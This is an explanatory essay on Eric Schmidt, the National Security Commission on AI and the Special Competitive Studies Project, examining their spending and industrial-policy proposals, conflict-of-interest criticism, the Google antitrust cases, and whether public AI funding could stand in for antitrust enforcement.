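# Eric Schmidt, the National Security Commission on AI and the Special Competitive Studies Project on scale, industrial policy, antitrust and China

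## Schmidt, the two bodies and the antitrust question

Eric Schmidt is an American technology executive and investor who ran Google for ten years and then became one of Washington's most active advocates of a national effort to stay ahead of China in artificial intelligence (AI). He has led two bodies with that purpose. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018, and it advised the government until October 2021. That same month Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a non-profit that continues the commission's work with private money. Both have urged the United States to spend more on AI and to organise itself better. Whether that programme also requires the government to leave large technology companies alone is a separate question, though people may assume it does because Schmidt ran Google.

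Industrial policy means government action to steer money and support to chosen industries or technologies. A national champion is a firm that a state favours so that it can win markets abroad and serve the state's aims. Scale means size as a source of advantage, but people who praise it may mean the computing power and data that go into an AI model, the size of a company, or the size of a public budget, and an argument for one of these is not an argument for the others. Antitrust is US law against monopolisation and against mergers that lessen competition.

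### Schmidt's posts and interests

Schmidt joined Google in 2001 and served as chief executive and chairman until 2011, according to his biography in the Special Competitive Studies Project's *Meet the SCSP team*. He stayed on as executive chairman until January 2018 and as a technical adviser until 2020. His government work overlapped with these posts. He led the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, from 2016 to 2020, according to his witness biography for a House hearing, *Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2025). He also became chair of NSCAI while still advising Google.

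He also has money in the field. Most of his fortune came from shares in Google, now part of Alphabet. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, named him among the investors in its first large funding round in May 2021, when he still chaired the commission. He has since gone into military drones, and in July 2025 his company Swift Beat agreed to supply them to Ukraine. Investors in AI and defence stand to gain from higher public spending on both, while Alphabet shareholders stand to gain from lenient antitrust enforcement, so the two interests would call for different advice.

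The commission finished its work in October 2021. Some of its members had abstained from parts of its 756-page final report. Miller (2021), in *As National AI Panel Shuts Down, New Think Tank Emerges*, reported that the team behind the report would continue with Schmidt's backing. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP, 2021) had announced its launch on 5 October, with a board that included Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence who had helped to lead the commission. More than a dozen people on SCSP's team page came from the commission, including its executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, who became SCSP's chief executive. The aims changed little, but SCSP is a private non-profit, so it does not have to comply with the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which applied to the commission and opens the meetings and records of advisory bodies to the public.

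Schmidt is probably still SCSP's chair, though the sources conflict. *谷歌前CEO施密特批中国AI开源* (2026), an item on the Chinese technology site IT之家, called him the former chair in June 2026, when it reported on a talk he had given at SCSP's own exhibition the month before. SCSP's team page listed him as chair in December 2025, and the Aspen Security Forum's speaker page, *Eric Schmidt*, still did in July 2026. A later version of the team page, the Special Competitive Studies Project's *Who We Are*, names no chair, but it also names no chief executive while listing that officer's assistant, so the omission doesn't show that Schmidt has left. Speaker biographies can be out of date, but the Chinese item gives no support for the word "former".

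### What antitrust law can do to a large firm

US antitrust law prohibits mergers that lessen competition and the use of unfair means to win or keep a monopoly. A company does not break the law by being large, or even by taking most of a market with a better product.

The earliest antitrust check is merger review. Firms planning a large deal must notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), pay a filing fee and wait while officials examine it. The officials can sue to block the deal. *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (Vaheesan, 2026) cites a congressional count of more than 260 acquisitions by Google between 2001 and 2020. They included YouTube, Android and the advertising firm DoubleClick, all of which Google bought while Schmidt was chief executive. DoubleClick's software was later central to a monopoly case.

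When a court has found an unlawful monopoly, it can impose a conduct remedy, which requires the firm to change its behaviour, for example by ending a kind of contract, sharing data or treating rivals' products like its own. Or it can order the firm to sell a business, which lawyers call divestiture or a structural remedy. Conduct rules leave the company whole and with the same reasons to favour itself, so someone has to keep watching it. In the advertising case, government lawyers warned that Google could go on manipulating its algorithms in ways too hard to detect. Google answered that the technology had to keep working and said its advertising exchange handled 55 million requests per second, as reported in ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026). The Supreme Court has described divestiture as drastic but also as the most effective antitrust remedy, which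 leaves a trial judge room to order it or decline to.

### The Google cases

The US government has won two monopoly cases against Google and has failed in both to break the company up.

The first Trump administration and 11 states brought the search case in October 2020. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had protected its monopoly by paying Apple, Samsung, Verizon and others billions of dollars a year to pre-install its search engine. Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022. In September 2025 Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, as the Justice Department wanted, and declined to ban the payments. Vaheesan, whose employer had filed briefs on the government's side, attributes the decision on payments to the harm a ban would do to the companies that receive them and to the competition that Google's search engine now faces from AI. Mehta did impose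 remedies lasting six years, which PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss* describes as giving competitors access to assets that Google had spent two decades building.

Google filed its notice of appeal on 16 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026), and the Justice Department and a group of states filed theirs on 3 February. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the government wants the appeals court to uphold the finding of monopoly but reverse the decision that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. The court had not yet set a date for argument when the Justice Department filed its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) on 21 October. The two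 sides have jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

The Biden administration and eight states brought the advertising case in January 2023. It concerns AdX, an exchange where publishers sell advertising space, and DFP, the former DoubleClick software they use to manage that space. Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google had forced publishers to use DFP to get access to AdX. The government asked her to make Google sell both products. She refused on 2 September 2026, and her full opinion became public two weeks later. It requires Google to connect both products to Prebid, an open-source bidding standard, and to submit AdX's bids in real time to software that competes with DFP. Google must also share data and may not favour itself in bidding.

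The Department of Justice (2026) called this "substantial relief" and said it was still considering its options. Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, judged that the two remedies together change very little for Google's monopolies. Investors seem to have viewed the search ruling similarly, since Alphabet's share price rose 45% in the year after it, though enthusiasm for the company's AI business accounts for some of that. Google appears to have appealed in the advertising case too, based on October filings in a related private suit, which Law360 summarises in *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*. The two agencies have now lost all three of their attempts to break up a major technology company, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, and trials against Amazon and Apple are still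 to come.

Google brought China into the search case at the remedy stage, arguing as the trial opened in April 2025 that a breakup could hurt the US economy in its contest with China. Haworth (2025), in *Don't buy what Google is selling*, a memo for the campaign group Tech Oversight Project, replied that monopoly was itself the security threat. The memo relied on Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, who had called the Chinese AI company DeepSeek "the canary in the coal mine". Google had cash, computing power and data, and US export controls limited its Chinese rivals' supply of chips, yet a cheaper competitor still challenged it. Haworth added that Google sells advertising to Chinese companies, which is hard to reconcile with its appeals to national security.

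Neither argument is strong. DeepSeek's success does not show that Google's monopolies had slowed American AI. Haworth described Google as falling behind, but by September 2026 Associated Press reporters were writing that AI had "turbocharged" the company. Google, in turn, had to show that losing a browser would lead to losing an AI race, yet a sale of Chrome would have left its laboratories and data centres where they were. China is not among the reasons Vaheesan reports for Mehta's refusal to ban the payments.

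### Four positions that people run together

Someone who wants the United States to beat China in AI may hold any of four views: that the government should spend more on the technology, that it should work with the leading firms because they have the talent and the computing power, that large firms innovate better than small ones, and that antitrust enforcement should ease. People often treat these views as a package, and a critic who has shown that a person holds one may feel justified in assuming that the person holds the rest.

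Joe Biden favoured public money and partnership but opposed easing antitrust. In 2022 he signed the CHIPS and Science Act, which committed tens of billions of dollars to semiconductor production, much of it in plants that companies such as Intel own and run. His 2021 executive order on competition, quoted in the AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023), said that the answer to foreign monopolies was "not the tolerance of domestic monopolization". His Justice Department later sued Google over advertising.

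A person can also think that big research budgets produce better AI and still object when a company pays a phone maker to keep rivals off the screen. SCSP ran a task force with the chip maker NVIDIA, and the task force's final report is *Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans*. This partnership is good evidence that SCSP works with leading firms, but it is not evidence of how SCSP would want officials to treat an NVIDIA merger.

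### The conflict-of-interest criticism

In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, accused industry and national security figures of using the race with China to resist regulation of those companies. Its evidence on antitrust comes mostly from the companies and their lobbyists. A photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 congressional hearing, which included the line that a breakup of Facebook "strengthens Chinese companies". In 2021 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Amazon, attacked a set of antitrust bills on security grounds, arguing in part that they could compel American firms to share data with foreign organisations and would restrict those firms' mergers while leaving foreign rivals free to buy companies. Former senior defence officials followed with a similar letter,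 and Politico later found that all twelve signatories had ties to organisations that large technology companies funded or were linked to.

The institute also noted that Beijing had been tightening antitrust enforcement against its own national champions, Alibaba and Tencent, which complicates the view that China shelters its largest companies. It acknowledged that Beijing might be acting less to protect competition than to reassert state control.

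The charge involves Schmidt through the two bodies. The institute stressed how smoothly the commission turned into SCSP, under the same leaders and with the same goals, and it objected to SCSP's description of technology platforms as tools of statecraft "too powerful to ignore". This part of the case is weaker, because the passages it quotes from SCSP concern the strategic value of platforms, industrial policy and the regulation of AI, and SCSP does not call for lighter antitrust enforcement in any of them. A closer link is Robert Atkinson, who heads a technology think tank and is on SCSP's list of expert advisers. The institute cites his articles among its examples of the argument against antitrust. But the list of advisers is long, and an adviser's opinions are not SCSP's.

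The institute also credited the commission for calling consolidation, the concentration of the industry's talent, computing power and start-ups in a few firms, a threat to American competitiveness. But it objected to a plan that later cited the commission's work, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which would give researchers outside the largest firms a shared supply of computing power and data. The institute expected that the government would have to rent the equipment from those same firms, so money meant to reduce their dominance would become their revenue. This objection is harder to answer than the one about motives because it does not depend on anyone's bad faith.

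In 2022 Politico reported that Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic initiative Schmidt co-founded in 2017, had indirectly paid the salaries of two people on the staff of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Its chief executive, Eric Braverman, responded in Axios' *Eric Schmidt's China alarm*. He pointed out that the law authorises the office to seek outside expertise, and said that Congress had created a way for philanthropies to supply talent "without any control". In the same article, Schmidt called antitrust "a domestic issue".

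That answers a charge of illegality, and perhaps a charge that Schmidt was giving orders, but not the worry that a donor with investments in AI gains access and goodwill in an office that helps shape AI spending. The same office designed NAIRR with the National Science Foundation. The science office does not review mergers or bring antitrust suits, and Axios did not connect the two salaries to any decision on competition policy.

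## What the commission's 2021 report proposed

In March 2021 NSCAI recommended to the President and Congress that federal spending on non-defence AI research double every year. The commissioners worried that a few large technology companies were gaining control of the field, so they proposed that the government fund new companies, as well as research and computing power outside the large ones.

### Why the commission wanted more government

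The commission's reasoning starts with China. In *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, chapter 9 of NSCAI's final report, the commissioners judged that China had a reasonable chance of becoming the leading centre of AI innovation in the coming decade. Beijing guides ministries, universities and companies through a series of AI plans and has national champions such as Alibaba and Tencent. American technology firms compete for market share and, according to NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021), "are not instruments of state power".

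The commissioners wanted companies and universities to keep doing most American AI work, but they doubted that this would be enough. In the draft they argued that even large technology firms could not be expected to compete with China's resources or to make the big investments the United States would need. They concluded that the country needed "a hybrid approach meshing government and private sector efforts".

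The commission concluded that the government should spend more itself to match China, rather than let the largest American firms grow, including by buying rivals. In the final version of Chapter 9, it denied wanting a state-directed economy or a Chinese-style fusion of military and civilian industry, and it asked for a better balance between government, industry and academia. The proposal was still industrial policy, and Schmidt and Work, the commission's leaders, defended it as such in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*. They wrote that this was no time for "abstract criticism of industrial policy" and compared their programme to the interstate highways, for which Congress committed $10 billion in 1956, or $96 billion in 2021 dollars.

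The commissioners also believed that an early lead in AI tends to grow. Advances "build on themselves and confer significant first-mover advantages", they wrote in NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary*. Data can be one reason. A service with more users collects more data, which its owner uses to improve it, and this attracts more users, until a few platforms have most of the market. This feedback can support opposite policies. It gives Washington a reason to value its own large platforms if a Chinese platform might otherwise win the world market, but it also keeps new companies out inside the United States. Schmidt and Work worried about barriers to new companies as well as about China. They feared that "only a few big companies and powerful states" would have the resources for the biggest breakthroughs.

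### The five harms of consolidation

The commission developed this worry in Chapter 11, on innovation. The January draft, which gives more evidence than the final version, listed five ways the consolidation of the AI industry threatened American competitiveness. The final report kept the warning, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation*, the plan of action that accompanies the chapter, repeats all five concerns.

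The first harm was a brain drain from universities. The commissioners cited a study that counted 131 AI professors who left for industry between 2004 and 2018, and another 90 who took company jobs while keeping a part-time university post. In 2019, 57% of new North American AI PhDs went to industry. Companies paid better and had the best computers and data, and federal grants had not kept up. In 2018 the National Science Foundation (NSF) funded $165 million of core AI research and lacked the money for another $185 million of proposals that reviewers had rated well.

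The commissioners expected the gap between rich and poor institutions to make a field that already lacked diversity even less diverse, which would limit its ability to build systems that work fairly for everyone. They also expected the gap to narrow the range of research, because companies answer to shareholders and have little reason to fund basic science or national security work that promises no profit. Machine learning had looked commercially hopeless twenty years earlier, and federal grants had sustained it. The draft cites a finding that 82% of the algorithms in use came from federally funded universities and non-profits, and 18% from private companies.

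The commissioners wrote that start-ups had fewer ways to grow because advanced models were becoming more expensive to develop and a leading technology company was likely to buy any promising newcomer. They thought weaker competition would make the whole industry less innovative. The last harm they described was the concentration of new jobs in a few regions. Clusters such as Silicon Valley help companies share knowledge and make them compete harder, but five coastal cities produced more than 90% of the country's new innovation jobs between 2005 and 2017.

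The evidence on acquisitions is the weakest part of this. A footnote in the draft states that large technology companies bought 90% of Silicon Valley's AI start-ups between 2013 and 2018, citing only a TechCrunch article. Later data from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) suggest a much less concentrated market. CSET's *Acquiring AI Companies* identifies 1,446 buyers over a decade. Apple made 28 purchases, Alphabet 23, Microsoft 18 and Meta 16, a total of 85. Even if all 85 had taken place in 2021, they would have been about a tenth of the 828 purchases made that year.

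The two sources don't measure quite the same thing. CSET's count extends far beyond Silicon Valley, and it treats the purchase of a small software firm the same as the purchase of a future rival. A large company could seriously harm competition with very few deals if it chose the right targets. Still, the 90% figure is weak evidence of consolidation. The commission's points about the cost of computing and the movement of researchers are better supported.

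### What the commission wanted to buy

In their largest proposal, the commissioners asked Congress to double federal spending on non-defence AI research and development every year until it reached $32 billion in the 2026 fiscal year. That would have brought it close to federal spending on biomedical research. They gave the starting point as $1 billion in 2020, but doubling from there reaches $32 billion in 2025. Reaching it in 2026 requires starting from $1 billion in 2021.

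| Fiscal year | Doubling from $1 billion in 2020 | Doubling that reaches $32 billion in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $1 billion | |
| 2021 | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| 2022 | $4 billion | $2 billion |
| 2023 | $8 billion | $4 billion |
| 2024 | $16 billion | $8 billion |
| 2025 | $32 billion | $16 billion |
| 2026 | | $32 billion |

Even on the slower schedule, Congress would have spent $62 billion from 2022 to 2026, more than half of it in the last year.

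Part of the money would go through a new agency, the National Technology Foundation. NSF mainly pays for science, and the commissioners wanted a sister organisation that would take more risks and bring inventions from the laboratory to the market. Its budget would grow to $20 billion a year by 2026. This sum overlaps only partly with the $32 billion, because the foundation would distribute some of the AI money but would also work on seven other fields, including biotechnology, quantum computing and semiconductors. The commission also wanted 30 more National AI Research Institutes, at a cost of $600 million.

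NSCAI's *Funding Recommendation Table* includes $8 billion for AI research at the Defense Department, which the commissioners wanted by 2025, according to the American Institute of Physics. This $8 billion and the $32 billion make up the $40 billion that Schmidt and Work called "a modest down payment". They put the cost of reviving American chip manufacturing at perhaps $35 billion and expected total federal spending to reach hundreds of billions.

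The commission proposed NAIRR to counter the concentration of computing power. It would give computing time, data sets, software tools and technical help to researchers and students whose identity and purpose the government had verified. NSCAI asked for $30 million a year at first, with private partners adding more, and expected the resource to grow as it gained users. The commission preferred to use companies' cloud services because a government data centre would be expensive to start. The AI Now Institute later objected that this arrangement would send the money back to the dominant firms. The sum was also tiny, less than a thousandth of $32 billion, even though the commissioners had identified access to computing power as a main reason why outsiders could not compete.

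The commission wanted the government to promote competition by helping start-ups disrupt older firms and become industry leaders themselves. It argued that if a strategic industry lacked competing firms, "one wrong bet by an incumbent" could end the country's technological lead. It proposed new technology clusters in neglected regions and simpler federal contracting. The Pentagon would aim to quadruple its contracts with early-stage technology companies over five years and follow its many small awards with larger ones. Small firms would be able to use secure government premises for classified work.

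These proposals all help challengers, but none restricts what a large company may do to a rival or which companies it may buy. *Joint Written Testimony* (Schmidt, Work and colleagues, 2021) presented the whole programme to two House subcommittees on 12 March 2021. It asked for changes to patent law, immigration, export controls and the screening of foreign investment, but neither it nor the report's executive summary proposed any antitrust measure.

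### What Congress and the companies spent

Congress followed the commission on chips by passing the CHIPS and Science Act, which provided money on the same order as Schmidt and Work's estimate. But research funding fell far short of the commission's target. The federal government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, according to *Innovation Lightbulb*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The commission's target for that year was $16 billion.

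Spending had therefore more than tripled since 2020, growing by roughly 27% a year. Even at that rate, it would not reach $32 billion until around 2035. SCSP (2024) had already complained that federal AI research fell "far short" of the commission's target. Congress often authorises more spending in a law than it later appropriates in the budget. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, found in June 2026 that this had happened to NSF, the Department of Energy and the government's standards institute. According to a Stanford University report it quoted, academics who have access to any AI chips can typically use between one and eight, while researchers in industry may have thousands.

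Private money grew much faster. CSIS puts private investment in American AI at more than $109 billion in 2024. That year Apple, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent $227 billion on research and development, according to ITIF's *Tip of the Iceberg* (2025). The paper defends large technology companies, and Robert Atkinson heads the think tank that published it. The $227 billion covers all the companies' research, so it overstates what they spent on AI. But it was about seven times the $32 billion that the commission wanted from the government, and it exceeded the federal budget for non-defence research.

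These figures weaken the commission's premise that even large firms might not make the necessary investments, since the firms went on to invest far more than the commission had proposed spending. ITIF praises them for this, but its figures don't show whether the money went to the basic research and national security work that the commissioners expected companies to neglect. The figures also show a widening gap between companies and universities, which supports the commission's prediction of what would happen if Washington did too little. Congress funded only about a fifth of the 2025 target, so the continued dominance of large firms isn't good evidence that the commission's remedy would have failed.

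### The commissioners and their employers

Congress and the executive branch nominated the 15 commissioners. Four worked for large technology companies: Andrew Jassy ran Amazon Web Services, Safra Catz led Oracle, Eric Horvitz was Microsoft's chief scientific officer and Andrew Moore worked for Google. The others included Mignon Clyburn, a former member of the Federal Communications Commission, the venture capitalist Gilman Louie and Jason Matheny, who had founded CSET. Defense One (2021) reported questions about how many seats the four companies held and noted that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, had sued the commission over its transparency.

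All four companies sold cloud computing, which NAIRR would need to rent. VentureBeat reported that Moore and Horvitz abstained on Chapters 2 and 11 because of perceived conflicts of interest. Chapter 2 covered the Pentagon's digital foundations and proposed a fund to speed up its purchases of commercial AI. Chapter 11 contained the proposals for civilian research money and NAIRR, along with the warning about consolidation.

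The abstentions show that the two men recognised the problem, but abstaining from a vote cannot undo any influence they had while the commission was drafting the text. A critic can point out that a commission with four seats for large technology companies chose remedies that would cost those companies nothing and might bring them business. But it also wrote that the industry's consolidation was a threat to the country, which would be odd for a commission captured by that industry. The commission's membership is a reason to examine its proposals more carefully, but it doesn't show that they were wrong.

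### Whether public money could replace antitrust

In May 2025, four years after the commission's report, CSET described a similar problem but proposed a different remedy. In *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, Corrigan argued that the United States needs a market that newcomers can enter and compete in, both to support innovation and to avoid a "digital monoculture" in which one failure or surprise affects everyone. Like the commission, he was addressing people who care about national security. He told The Capitol Forum, in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition with Jack Corrigan*, that the industry would keep consolidating around the large technology companies if nobody intervened.

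Corrigan wanted the government to act soon, beginning with targeted measures to promote competition. He argued that the market's structure was starting to become fixed and that delay would let the incumbents extend their power across the industry. He also thought that export controls gave Chinese companies a strong incentive to find disruptive new methods, which a complacent American industry might miss. The government could start with deals between large firms and start-ups. Some of these work much like mergers but appear to escape the existing rules, so CSET suggested that competition authorities may need to update their procedures.

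This is a gap in the commission's plan. A federal grant can help a start-up survive its first years, and a Pentagon contract can help it grow, but neither prevents Google or Microsoft from buying it later. Success might even make it more attractive to buy. If acquisitions were making it harder for new companies to grow, as the commissioners believed, merger review was the obvious tool to consider alongside grants and contracts.

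The commission's choice is easier to defend for the other harms. Breaking up a large company would not return professors to universities or create jobs outside the coastal cities. It also would not make shareholders pay for research without commercial prospects, and a smaller firm might do less of it. Training advanced models would still be expensive, and shared public computing addresses that more directly than a lawsuit can. Antitrust cases are also slow. The search case against Google began while the commission was still working, and the appeals have yet to be heard. The commission thought China could take the lead within a decade, so it had good reason to prefer money that Congress could appropriate the next year.

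The commission could also say that antitrust was not its job. NSCAI's *Preface* sets out its legal task, which was to recommend ways of developing AI to meet the country's "national security and defense needs". Congress told it to look at competitiveness, research investment, the workforce, military risks, ethics and data standards. The law did not name competition between American companies, and a national security body would have had less expertise in that subject than the Justice Department or the FTC.

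But the commissioners read their task broadly when they wanted to. They made recommendations on schooling, green cards and what American law should allow people to patent, none of which is obviously closer to defence than merger policy. Congress had included "national competitiveness" in their mandate, and they had themselves written that consolidation was damaging it. The mandate can explain why the commission did not draft a new antitrust law, but it does little to explain why the commissioners, when they testified that March, did not even ask Congress to have the antitrust agencies look into the problem they had described, of a few large companies buying up start-ups.

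## What the Special Competitive Studies Project added

In November 2022 SCSP called for a "techno-industrial strategy", a joint public and private effort in strategic technologies. The commission had focused on research funding, chips and the government's own use of AI. SCSP kept those aims but moved further into the wider economy, wanting the government to help factories adopt new technology, share the financial risk of building factories and negotiate trade agreements around particular technologies.

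### The five pillars

SCSP set out the strategy in *Restoring the Sources of Techno-Economic Advantage*, an interim report by its economy panel. When SCSP announced the report, it said the strategy was meant to fill gaps in economic and national security and to spread technology across the market, a process economists call diffusion.

The strategy's five pillars are secure access to critical inputs ("production"), digital infrastructure ("pipes"), a stronger workforce ("people"), extending American financial leadership into the digital age ("project"), and countering what SCSP called Beijing's "techno-economic malpractice" ("pushback").

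SCSP departed most from the commission in its emphasis on diffusion. The commission had worried mainly about who would invent the next generation of AI. SCSP cared about machine shops and phone networks as well as laboratories, because a country can lead in research and still gain little if most of its companies don't change how they work.

In a summary of its autumn reports, SCSP (2022) also called for a new organisation, based on "a new public-private model", to choose national technology priorities and plan how to adopt them. Liza Tobin, who directed the economy panel, spoke of "targeted intervention in key sectors" in partnership with business. This is industrial policy, but it doesn't require officials to choose a national champion within each sector.

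### Moving risk from investors to the state

SCSP updated the strategy in May 2024 as part of a broader plan, *Vision for Competitiveness*. Its economic chapter, *Catalyze Enduring Economic Advantage in the AI Era*, starts from China's share of world output in advanced industries such as aerospace, biotechnology and microelectronics. That share rose from 3% in 1998 to 25% in 2020. SCSP argued that much of this growth came at the expense of the United States and its allies, and that decades of outsourcing had left Americans unable to make key technologies at home.

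Private investors often avoid the stage between a working prototype and mass production, because a factory costs a great deal and may take longer to pay off than they are willing to wait. SCSP thought they would stay away "unless governments can absorb a share of the risk", and proposed three ways for governments to do that.

A blended fund combines public and private money, with the public money reducing the risk to private investors. Suppose a factory costs $100 million and the government contributes $30 million and agrees to take the first losses. If the business fails and its assets sell for $70 million, the private investors recover everything and taxpayers lose $30 million. SCSP did not specify terms like these. It also did not say what share of the profits the public should receive if an investment succeeded, which matters just as much to whether the bargain is fair.

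SCSP also wanted to expand lending by the Export-Import Bank, the government's export credit agency. The bank traditionally helped foreign customers buy American goods, but its Make More in America initiative finances factories in the United States. The bank bears the loss if a borrower defaults. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the president expand production that the military needs through grants, loans and promises to buy goods. A promise to buy assures a company that it will have a customer if it builds a plant.

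The commission had mostly wanted the government to pay for research that companies would not do. SCSP proposed that the government also support commercial production, where a private owner keeps the plant and probably most of the gains.

### Small manufacturers and scale

SCSP doubted that the United States could beat China by building bigger factories. It wanted industrial AI, robotics and 3D printing to make production "more distributed, flexible, and sustainable", which could begin to offset China's advantages in "scale-based manufacturing". American plants would compete on cost, customisation and how quickly they could change products. SCSP suggested a national goal of 1,000 factories run largely by software.

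SCSP paid particular attention to small and medium-sized manufacturers, which it called the backbone of the sector. These firms are slow to adopt new technology. SCSP proposed that the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a federal programme that advises them, help them choose and install AI and robots. It complained that the United States funds this programme and its sister network, Manufacturing USA, at about a tenth of the level of other industrial countries. It also asked policymakers to make it easier for small manufacturers to raise money for new equipment.

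SCSP favoured large-scale public spending and wanted some large factories, but it also expected many smaller producers to be part of the answer to China, so its position was not a simple preference for large firms. Its trade proposals are more likely to benefit big companies. A new Tech Export Accelerator would help American firms find foreign projects, prepare bids and close sales. A start-up could use it, but the companies that bid for foreign telephone networks or data centres tend to be large. A government that repeatedly helps the same few bidders may unintentionally create national champions.

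If small manufacturers can get industrial AI from only a few suppliers, those suppliers can raise prices when the government subsidises its adoption. The spread of the technology therefore depends partly on competition among the companies that sell it, and SCSP had no proposal for protecting that competition.

### Computing, energy and advanced AI

SCSP's later work on AI has more to do with the largest companies because it concerns data centres and the most capable models. In September 2024 it brought together officials, technologists and energy executives for a summit. SCSP's *Memo to the President on AI & Energy* (2024) cited an estimate by Charles Meyers, the chair of the data centre company Equinix, that AI needs 13 times more energy per cabinet of equipment than traditional computing. That December SCSP (2024) urged the government to enforce strict deadlines for environmental reviews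 and permits, particularly for advanced nuclear reactors and renewable energy. Power companies and reactor developers would benefit directly, and cloud companies would also gain because they need the electricity.

SCSP's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a memo for the incoming Trump administration, proposed "moonshot" programmes to win a contest with China over artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most intellectual work. The idea already had a following in Washington. *Eric Schmidt's blueprint for US technology strategy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared SCSP's May 2024 plan with *Situational Awareness*, an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published a month later, and concluded that fairly mainstream policy discussion had been moving in the same direction.

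*AGI with PJ Maykish*, SCSP's notes to a podcast episode about the memo, lists the Apollo programme, the Manhattan Project and Operation Warp Speed as the models for these programmes. For the Manhattan Project, the army hired large industrial companies such as DuPont to build and run its plants, whereas Warp Speed supported several rival vaccine makers at once, including Moderna, which had never brought a product to market. An AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project could tie the government to one or two laboratories, while one modelled on Warp Speed would keep more of them competing.

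In July 2025 SCSP (2025) welcomed the White House's AI Action Plan as broadly in line with its own views. It said it had long argued for "unleashing private sector innovation" through investment in semiconductors and data centres. In the plan, the White House also told the FTC to review investigations begun under Biden, in case they rested on legal theories that would burden AI innovation. SCSP's praise for the plan's main themes is too general to count as support for that instruction.

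Manufacturing and diffusion have remained on SCSP's agenda. By late October 2026, SCSP's home page was promoting *The Open Frontier*, a report on how America can win "the AI diffusion race", and the preliminary findings of a commission on robotics. That commission wants the country to build and deploy robots "at scale", which here refers to the number of machines in use, not the size of their manufacturers.

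### What SCSP leaves out

SCSP does not mention antitrust, mergers or competition policy in its announcement of the 2022 strategy or in the 2024 economic chapter. It has published many other documents and may have discussed the subject in those, but the economic chapter is where a position on it would most naturally appear.

In the chapter, SCSP called for the government to build or overhaul the institutions responsible for economic competitiveness. It named the Commerce Department's export control and trade offices, the US Trade Representative and the International Trade Commission, and asked for a White House official to coordinate economic security. It left out the FTC and the Justice Department's antitrust division. The unfair competition that concerned it was China's subsidised exports, theft of intellectual property and forced technology transfer. SCSP described American companies as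 victims of these practices or as partners of the government, and did not consider that one American company might be holding back another.

SCSP developed a much fuller industrial policy than the commission's, but the commission's warning about consolidation is missing from its main economic proposals.

### ITIF's case for large firms

Robert Atkinson, head of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), was the economy panel's senior adviser when SCSP launched the strategy. At the launch he warned that China's state-directed economy was challenging American leadership in technology. He also influenced the 2024 chapter, in which SCSP took its figures on China's industrial growth from a report he co-wrote and cited his articles on trade and economic strategy.

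ITIF's *Why Big Tech Matters for National Security* goes much further than SCSP, arguing that breaking up the largest technology companies would fragment research the country needs. A big firm can spread the cost of a risky project over more sales, so it can afford work that would ruin a smaller one. Many small firms might together spend as much and produce more patents, but ITIF thinks they would struggle to pool their money into the few very large investments that quantum computing and advanced AI require. China can use state funds for such investments, while the United States relies on companies.

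The argument has some force, since a dominant business can use its profits to pay for research with no early return. GPT-4, one of ITIF's main examples, cost far more than $100 million in computing, which supports ITIF's point about the sums involved. But OpenAI was a young company when it built the model with Microsoft's money and data centres, so a smaller organisation can do the research if it can raise the capital. ITIF also credits "intense competition among large players" with driving innovation, and antitrust enforcement is one way to keep that competition going.

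SCSP has not adopted ITIF's argument in either of its two main economic documents. The 2024 chapter even cites an ITIF paper on helping technology start-ups grow when it argues for public finance for manufacturers.

### Wu's case for antitrust as industrial policy

Tim Wu, a Columbia law professor who advised Biden on competition, takes nearly the opposite view from ITIF. In his draft paper *Antitrust and Industrial Policy*, he argues that antitrust is itself a tool of industrial policy. Unlike subsidies and tariffs, which help an industry, antitrust disciplines it. Companies that have to compete at home must keep improving, and new industries have room to grow around an essential platform when a monopolist cannot block access to it.

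Wu's leading example is AT&T, the telephone monopoly that the government sued in 1974 and broke into eight companies in 1984. The stated goal was cheaper long-distance calls, but the case also helped equipment makers and early online services, which later supplied the internet to consumers. Wu argues that subsidies could have achieved the same result only if Congress had recognised in the 1970s that online services deserved support, and nobody proposed such support.

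Wu then compares four American industries that received help with research, mostly through the military. The government brought major antitrust cases in computing and telecommunications, against IBM, AT&T, Microsoft and Intel. It was gentler with cars and aerospace. It prepared a case against General Motors in the 1960s but never filed it, and in the 1990s it let Boeing buy its rival McDonnell Douglas. Computing and telecommunications grew faster and produced new challengers, while Boeing, General Motors and Ford still dominate their industries.

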